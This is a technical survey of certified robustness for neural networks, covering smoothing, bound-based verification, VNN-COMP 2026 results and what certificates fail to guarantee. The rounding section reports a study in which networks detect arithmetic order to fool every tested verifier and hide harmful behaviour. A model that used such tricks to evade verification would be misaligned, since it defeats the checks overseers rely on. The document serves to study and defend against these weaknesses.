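Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) therefore found the directions in which the training images vary most. For CIFAR-10, they kept each image's coordinates along 450 of the 3,072 directions, added noise only to those coordinates, rebuilt the image and classified it. Keeping only these coordinates removes any change along the discarded directions before classification, so the certificate covers such changes whatever their size.

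This fixes a real weakness. Against an unprotected network, attacks confined to directions with little variation succeeded about as often as ordinary attacks when allowed changes roughly four times as large, and people could still easily recognise the images.

Pfrommer and colleagues measured success by the volume of the certified region. The median volume was at least 10^−3175 of the space of possible images, compared with 10^−4377 for ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. Over 3,072 dimensions, this gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of about 2.5 in each. Within the 450 retained directions, the radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the guaranteed ℓ2 distance hardly grew. The ℓ∞ guarantee probably gains little too. This is because no change of a given ℓ∞ size has a greater ℓ2 length than brightening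 every pixel equally, and overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones with m and n values and smoothed them separately. (Sun and colleagues' method for choosing σ has the same name but is unrelated.) Without the split, their upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is proportional to 1/√d. The radius formula for a fixed σ does not contain d, so this limit presumably applies when the total amount of noise is fixed. With the split, the limit is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n. For equal halves this is about 2.8/√d, so the constant improves but the limit still shrinks at the same rate as d grows.

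### Learning more about the classifier

A certificate can also avoid the 2020 limits by using more information than the vote shares under one kind of noise. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier method that does this by computing many statistics of the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower.

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take a second vote with a different noise distribution. The worst base classifier consistent with the first vote would produce a particular result in the second. If the measured result is different, the proof can rule that classifier out and certify a larger radius. Under assumptions that they describe as mild, the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to √d. Dividing by √d to convert it to an ℓ∞ radius would then give one that does not shrink with dimension.

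This is the only one of these approaches that improves the rate itself, but only for classifiers that meet the assumptions, and the measured gains are more modest. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) improved the constant in the √d result by using another family of noise distributions, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the original method.

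### Smoothing on feasible sets

Noise often produces impossible inputs, such as pixels darker than black. A system could discard these and count votes only from the noisy copies that fall in a feasible set. Khilji and colleagues used an example with inputs on a line to show that the usual formula can give a false certificate when applied to the vote shares among the remaining copies. They also proved that the formula remains valid if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

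The images whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form a convex set. We can keep the noisy copies in this set by drawing each value directly from a Gaussian cut off at 0 and 1. This gives the same distribution as adding Gaussian noise and discarding every copy with a value out of range, which would be impractical. Even for a mid-grey image with σ = 0.5, each value has only a 68% chance of staying in range, so essentially no copy with 150,528 values would survive. Cutting off the values also makes the noisy images look more realistic, which might help the network. The radius formula is unchanged, so converting the radius to ℓ∞ still means dividing by √d.

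For non-convex sets, Khilji and colleagues proved a different certificate, which requires a limit on how much the surviving noise can vary in any direction, wherever its centre is. They tested it on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, with a filter that kept only copies in two bands along a chosen direction. The table gives the number of images correctly certified.

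| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.2 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, counting discarded copies in the total | 725 | 0 |
| Filter, new certificate | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The new certificate recovers much of what the filter loses, but ordinary smoothing still certifies more images. In a separate test of a published confidence filter, a comparison of nine thresholds on development images found that not filtering worked best.

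## Proofs that work from the network's weights

Smoothing involves running a network on many noisy copies of an input. Anyone who has the weights can instead calculate what the network does to a whole set of inputs at once. The resulting proof applies to the original network, has no added noise or sampling error, and can cover properties other than whether the label stays constant. Exact calculation can take far too long, so most methods compute bounds on the output, and a proof succeeds only if the bounds are tight enough.

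### Interval bounds by hand

Most of these methods were developed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and returns max(0, a), which is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The output m is the margin, the score for label A minus the score for label B, so the network predicts A whenever m is positive. At the input (1, 1), m is 2.5. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, so both can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. We want to prove that the network still predicts A for every such input.

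Interval bound propagation carries a range for each number through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU units, h₁ lies between 0 and 4, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The margin is lowest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest, so m is at least 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5.

The true minimum is 0.5, so the label is safe, but a bound of −1.5 doesn't prove it. The calculation combined h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, and no input produces both, because h₂ is 2 only when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, which makes h₁ equal to 2. Interval bounds don't account for the two units sharing their inputs. In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

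The method costs only about as much as running the network twice. It works best on networks whose training kept the intervals narrow.

### Linear and semidefinite relaxations

A linear relaxation preserves some of the connection between units by bounding each one with straight lines. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The sum x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU function lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so

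h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 0.5. The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, so the bound is −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still too low for a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar method that uses zonotopes, shapes made of a centre plus adjustable amounts of several fixed directions. A zonotope also gives −0.5 here.

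Semidefinite relaxations also track products of pairs of units. For each unit with input a and output p, let q = p − a. Then p and q are never negative, and at least one of them is 0, so pq = 0. Put all the p's and q's and the number 1 into a list v, and write the product of every pair of entries into a table V. The condition pq = 0 sets one entry of V to zero, which is easy to handle. The requirement that V be a table of products from a single list is hard to handle, so the standard semidefinite relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that wᵀVw is at least 0 for every list of numbers w.

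*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires every entry of V to be at least 0. The real network always meets this requirement, because products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, but the standard version leaves it out. A still stricter condition would make the answer exact, but even checking whether a given table satisfies it is NP-hard.

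The table has about n² entries for n units, so it quickly becomes too large. Zhang and colleagues write V as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n. However, the new problem can have false minima. A solver that stops at one will give a margin that is too high, which could lead to a false certificate, so they added a check that confirms when the solver has found the true minimum of the relaxation.

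On random networks with two inputs, ten ReLU units and one output, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. It also stayed close to exact on somewhat wider and deeper networks, where the standard semidefinite bounds got looser. But all these networks were tiny and untrained, so the August 2026 results don't show that the relaxation can certify useful networks. The check also still requires solving a problem as large as the original relaxation, and Zhang and colleagues leave that difficulty to future work.

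### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem. In the example, we can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so m = 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0, so m = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the label can't change. The table compares the three methods on this network. The last column gives the certified radius in ℓ∞, the largest change to either input for which the method proves that the label stays the same.

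| Method | Lower bound on m at radius 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.63 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce over a billion. Branch and bound avoids most of them by computing a quick bound for each case and splitting the case further only if the bound doesn't prove the property. It can also split the range of an input, which works well when the network has few inputs.

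Exact solvers encode the same choice differently. A mixed-integer program gives each uncertain unit a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For h₂, the constraints are h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ a, h₂ ≤ 2z and h₂ ≤ a + 2(1 − z), where a = x₁ − x₂. Setting z to 1 forces h₂ = a, and setting it to 0 forces h₂ = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for the lowest margin. Other exact tools, including Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017), use logic solvers.

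### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy because it only requires running the network, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

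Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the connection. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes such puzzles in networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a variable and can take any value from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold, and the other is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the property is then a solution to the puzzle.

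Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't predict how long verifying a particular network will take. It also doesn't limit incomplete methods, which may return "unknown". However, hard cases may not be rare accidents. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that slightly randomising the weights does not remove the difficulty.

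The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. NP-completeness doesn't depend on it, but finer lower bounds did, including one in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Those bounds lost their support when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

### Aircraft advisories

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The version that researchers verify consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance ρ (in feet) to the other aircraft, the direction θ to it and its relative heading ψ (both in radians), and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int (in feet per second). The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives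 the advice with the lowest score.

One of the ten standard properties says that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards us, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". As a formula, for all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.14, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

the outputs must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

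Unlike robustness around a single photograph, this property covers every encounter of a certain kind. People can write down the relevant input ranges because there are only five inputs.

Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each gives 186 cases. In the original tests, these cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. They proved the property above for 42 networks and refuted it for the other three.

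### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verification tools. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
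| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts cannot be turned into certified accuracies, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the easiest cases. A network's size is also a poor measure of how hard a case is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but it had just 18 cases, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel.

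The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the benchmarks, which may have favoured its tool. But the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

Verification tools can have bugs. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues suggest eventually requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

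Ladner and colleagues report ordinary certified accuracy for networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The limit on ℓ∞ changes is in brightness levels out of 255.

| Images | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
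| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, possibly because of the timeouts. If all the cases that timed out were provable, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Designers can avoid the search by building a network whose output provably changes slowly. If the list of scores moves by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance that the input moves, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × L. The label is therefore safe within a radius of

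(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L)

The numerator of this fraction is the margin. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar radius for other norms. Brau and colleagues point out that once L is known, computing a certificate takes only one run of the network.

Multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a much larger L than necessary, but it works well for our small network. The first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every distance by exactly √2. The ReLU units never increase distances, and the last step multiplies them by at most √2. The product is 2, so the margin of 2.5 at the input (1, 1) gives an ℓ2 radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25. There is no extra √2 because the network outputs the margin directly. The radius is exact, since the margin falls to 0 at (1, −0.25), which is 1.25 away from the input.

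The bound is tight because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Ordinary layers stretch some directions much more than others, and multiplying their constants assumes that a change always lies in the direction each layer stretches most. If this assumption overstated each layer's effect by a factor of 1.5, the bound for 20 layers would be about 3,300 times too large.

*LipNeXt* therefore uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. Its ImageNet networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1. These networks are much larger than any in VNN-COMP, but the method only works for networks designed this way from the start.

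### Rounding

Rounding can invalidate these proofs too, because most of them assume the network calculates with exact real numbers. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. A network that computes its margin as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5 from left to right should get 0.5, but in single precision it gets −0.5 and returns the other label. A guarantee correctly proved for the real-number network would then be false for the program.

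Careful tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds are guaranteed to contain the exact real-number result, and also the computer's result if the tool adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed program. But graphics cards often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a different order can give a result outside the bounds.

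Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the additions and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. An attacker who knows where a network will run could hide harmful behaviour from the verifier. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution. Another approach is to check the program itself, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, from single functions to whole networks, to test tools that do this.

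Rounding also affects counterexamples. VNN-COMP used to accept inputs that broke a property's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, inputs have had to obey the limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

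### Proofs about a secret model

All of these methods require access to the weights, which companies often keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a company could use one to prove that its network has a certificate while keeping the network private.

Zero-knowledge systems usually represent fractions using whole numbers in a limited range, which loses even more precision than floating-point arithmetic. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (September 2026) found that earlier systems had overlooked this loss and could issue false certificates. Their system computes interval bounds that remain sound in this arithmetic, for both fully connected and convolutional networks.

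For individual fairness, the property that similar people get similar results, Das and colleagues' system was up to about 100 times faster than the best earlier one. They also believe it is the first to certify robustness in zero knowledge.

### Comparison with smoothing

The table sets the two approaches side by side, with Lipschitz networks in their own column because their costs are so different.

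| | Bounds and case splitting | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false certificate | None, apart from rounding and bugs | None, apart from rounding and bugs | Usually 0.1% per input |
| Classifier covered | The original network | A specially designed network | A smoothed version of any classifier |
| Network size | Up to 138 million parameters, in a few cases | 1–2 billion parameters | No limit from the method |
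| Cost per input | Under a second to many minutes | One run | Often 100,000 runs |
| Properties | Many kinds of input-output property | Stability under small changes | Stability under small changes |

For ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, the two approaches give similar results at small radii. Smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, which covers changes of up to 2.3 levels, and the best network above reached 66.0% at 2 levels. Smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover changes of 8 levels, where interval-based training and branch and bound certified 35.5% of images.

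Weight-based methods cover a much wider range of properties than smoothing does. The VNN-COMP benchmarks include checks that a predicted power-grid setting stays within physical limits and that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Smoothing cannot directly prove the ACAS Xu property above, because that property concerns a whole region of encounters rather than small changes to one input.

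### How far the methods reach into transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The vision transformers at VNN-COMP had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 cases where each pixel could change by one brightness level, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT's result needs confirmation because the tool received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and because this benchmark's designers had removed cases with known adversarial examples, which made false proofs harder to detect.

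*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses bounds to check whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word (or part of a word) after very small changes to the numbers that represent the text so far. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Some certificates were false with a factor of 1.5, but with a factor of 2 the researchers found no false ones in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The certificates are weaker than proofs because the researchers chose the factor by experiment.

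Guarantees can also weaken for words far from the end of a text, and a network's design can matter as much as its size. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested changes to one word's representation at various distances from the end. In GRUs and LSTMs, two older kinds of network that read text one step at a time, the certified radius at a distance of 128 was typically at most a thousandth of its value at the last position. In Mamba, a newer alternative to transformers, the radius at a distance of 1,024 was typically still at least a tenth of its last-position value.

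Even a perfect bound on these numbers would not directly cover changes to the wording, because replacing a word causes a large jump in its representation. The sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP handle this with a box around the representations of many paraphrases of a sentence. The tools then verify a small network's labels for every point in the box. But the proof does not cover the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers, and it applies to a new paraphrase only if that model places it inside the box.

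## What a certificate leaves unsaid

Suppose a company sorts photographs with a smoothed classifier and accepts an answer only if it comes with a certificate. Even if every certificate is true, the company is still making four assumptions:

1. Attackers stay inside the threat model, for example by keeping every change below a given ℓ2 size.
2. The classifier labels the unaltered image correctly.
3. Nobody altered the image before it arrived.
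4. The labels capture what the company cares about.

The company also relies on the certifier's code being correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes flaws in an earlier certifier's code and arithmetic that could cause it to certify non-robust inputs as robust.

### Constancy without correctness

A certificate proves that the label stays constant, whether or not it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. If the fixed label is "cat", a picture of a dog gets the same certificate as a picture of a cat. Sampling wouldn't reveal the problem, because 100,000 votes would give a radius of about 0.33 each time.

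All these certificates are true. They even understate the classifier's stability, since no change to the input can alter the smoothed label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had made a similar point about a classifier that always gives the same answer. Its label stays the same even when the input changes in ways that ought to alter it.

Certified accuracy does show that the classifier is useless, because Cohen and colleagues count an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier would certify every image but have a certified accuracy of only 10%. Calculating this figure requires test images whose true labels are already known. For a new photograph, the company has a predicted label and a radius, but no true label to check the prediction against.

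*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports the share of ImageNet images certified with any label and the share certified with the correct label. The difference is the share certified with a wrong label. Both networks below used σ = 0.5, and the vision transformer had a denoiser in front of it.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Certified, any label | Certified, correct label | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
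|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 91.8% | 59.4% | 35% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 0.5 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

A larger radius is some evidence that the label is right, but even at radius 0.75, between a tenth and a fifth of the certificates were for wrong labels. The transformer's figures may be unusually poor, since Carlini and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 77.1% with a similar system at the same noise level. Other versions might therefore certify fewer mistakes. But these results are all for ordinary images, and an attacker who can choose what to submit could look for an unaltered photograph that the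 classifier gets wrong.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) separately reports conditional certified accuracy, the share of certified outputs that are correct. Its networks predict an angle, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. At the largest radius, its method certified only 5% of inputs, with an average error of 1.94 degrees. A method can therefore be very reliable on the inputs it certifies while certifying hardly any, so readers need both figures.

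### Certified adversarial examples

The certificate is centred on the image the classifier receives, which may already be an adversarial example. Suppose a smoothed classifier has a flat boundary between "dog" and "cat", and a picture of a dog lies 0.6 from it. An attacker moves the picture straight across the boundary.

| ℓ2 size of the change | Label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dog | 0.6 |
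| 0.5 | dog | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | cat | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | cat | 0.9 |

The picture altered by 1.5 has the wrong label, "cat", and a larger certified radius than the original. Its certificate is still true, because every image within 0.9 of the altered picture also gets the label "cat". The original picture is 1.5 away, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, proved that a certificate rules out an adversarial example if the attacker does stay inside the threat model. Suppose the attacker changes an image by at most r, and the altered image has a certificate of radius r. The original is then within r of the altered image, so the model must give both the same label. In this case, the company doesn't need the third assumption. The dog example is consistent with this result, because the attacker moved the picture further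 than the certified radius.

A system can use this result by fixing r in advance and rejecting any image with a smaller certified radius. This makes an attack harder even for someone who ignores the threat model. If the original image has a certified radius R₀, every image within R₀ of it has the original label, while every image within r of an accepted adversarial example has a different label. The two regions can't overlap, so the attacker must change the image by at least R₀ + r. In the dog example, with r = 0.5, the attacker needs a change of at least 1.1 instead of 0.6.

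A change larger than the certified radius may still be invisible. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 1.1 spread evenly over all the values is less than one brightness level. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that images altered beyond the certified radius could look natural, get a wrong label and still receive a certificate. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, it was 0.38 for the altered images and 0.61 for natural ones.

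Attackers can also make a kind of change outside the threat model, and Mohapatra and colleagues note that a classifier with the best guarantees in one norm may do poorly in another. Releasing certificates can help attackers find smaller successful changes, so *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) advises keeping them confidential.

### When the true label changes

A certified radius can be too large for the task. If the region around a picture of a 3 includes pictures that people would read as a 5, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer for those pictures.

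Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They used an existing network with a certified accuracy of 87% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered 100 images with a program and 50 by hand, trying to turn each digit into a different one. They then asked 40 people to read the results.

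At least 70% of the readers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network still gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, which is very good by the usual measure. But it agreed with the readers on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same under changes that people could see.

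Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the program's images that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with their labels 51% of the time, while the robust networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a tidy dataset lets a network rely on features that predict the label well in that dataset but don't define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number.

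A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose every picture of a cat were closer to every other picture of a cat than to a picture of anything else, and the same held for all the other classes. We could then label any new picture correctly by comparing it with one example from each class and choosing the closest.

For most photographs, the radii that smoothing can certify are too small to cause this problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while Hedayatnia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of only 29% on ImageNet at radius 3. Small objects are more vulnerable, because an ℓ2 change of 3 can erase an object of 75 pixels that differs from its background by 0.2 in each colour. If that object were a distant pedestrian, a certificate for the label "clear road"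 could cover both the empty road and the road with someone on it.

Certified accuracy usually misses such errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that nobody knows the true labels of all the neighbouring images, so researchers give them the label of the image at the centre. They check that the classifier is right at the centre and gives the same answer around it, but not whether that answer is right for the neighbours. The resulting score can exceed the paper's upper limit on how often any classifier could be robustly correct.

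Mangal and colleagues state the missing assumption. They prove that accuracy under any attack within radius r is at least the certified accuracy, provided that true labels stay constant within r of every original image and that images with different labels are at least 2r apart. They call these conditions mild and cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the second. That evidence doesn't establish the first, because the images in a dataset can be far apart even when people would relabel some of the images between them, as the MNIST experiment shows.

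### What the labels leave out

A classifier trained on ImageNet can give a certified label to a picture of something outside ImageNet's list of classes. A classifier is also usually one part of a larger system, so even a correct, certified "stop sign" label doesn't show that a car will stop.

Mangal and colleagues say that how a classifier's robustness affects the safety of the whole system is relatively unexplored. They cite work on vision-based control in which a more accurate vision component led to stronger proofs about the whole system. Robustness could help indirectly in that setting, because the networks tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. The proof about the system still needs its own specification, such as which movements count as safe.

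### False reassurance

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certificates risk becoming "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Someone who reads that a model has "guaranteed" robustness may expect it to withstand attacks in general. Cullen and colleagues also find that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They consider the replies that a partial guarantee still removes a class of attacks and that misuse is a problem of communication.

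The first reply is correct for attacks inside the threat model. Mangal and colleagues go further and treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. They doubt that anyone could formally specify every change that preserves a picture's meaning. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They also acknowledge that norm-bounded threat models can be too narrow, and that they can be too strict because these models let the attacker control every pixel, which many real attackers can't do.

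The value of this partial guarantee depends on what else keeps the attacker's changes small. If anyone can upload any picture, for example, nothing limits those changes, and the attacker can make one larger than the certificate covers. Requiring a certificate still rules out the smallest attacks, but the company can't tell how many attackers will switch to another kind.

Clearer wording would correct some misunderstandings. Instead of "this image is certified robust", a system could report that any original image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of this one would have received the same label. This doesn't imply that the label is correct. However the result is worded, though, the user still doesn't know whether the original was within that distance.

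### Use outside research

There is little evidence that anyone uses these certificates in practice. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were "not widely adopted", even though companies were deploying models known to be vulnerable. Two years later, Cullen, Montague and colleagues described certification as having "low levels of technology readiness". A brief web search found no production system that relies on smoothing certificates, although companies need not disclose their defences. Salman and colleagues applied smoothing to commercial image-recognition services, but they were outside researchers running an experiment.

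The amount of computation smoothing requires is one obstacle to using it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls smoothing "often too expensive for deployment". Mangal and colleagues also consider it too slow for checking inputs as they arrive and prefer networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Speed matters less when a developer uses certificates to evaluate a model before release.

A faster certificate would still leave many inputs uncertified. If a company used the ResNet-50 from the table and accepted only images certified at radius 0.5, it would reject about 45% of ordinary photographs and mislabel about 13% of those it accepted. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* suggests using its less compute-intensive method for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness and deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

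## Certificates for text classifiers and prompt filters

Gaussian noise suits images because a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. Computers store words as numbers too, but adding 0.07 to the code for "cat" does not give a word slightly different from "cat". Norms also only compare inputs of the same length. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a text, every later word moves along one place, and a position-by-position comparison finds changes almost everywhere. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

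One workaround is to add Gaussian noise to the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. The certificate then covers small changes to these numbers, but usually not the larger change caused by replacing a word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) calculated that the certificates from one such method cover no edits in texts of more than two words.

The alternative is to apply noise to whole words. The noise must then turn two similar texts into the same copy often enough that the classifier's votes on them are close.

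### Masking words and swapping synonyms

Random masking, the text version of random ablation for images, replaces each word with a blank marker with probability β. The proof for images also applies here. If an attacker substitutes d words, the mask hides all of them with probability β^d, so the top label can lose at most 1 − β^d of the votes. With β = 0.9 and five substitutions, that loss is at most 41%, so the label is safe if it started with more than 91% of the votes.

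Masking keeps every word in its place, so the proof applies only when both texts have the same length. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids the certificate.

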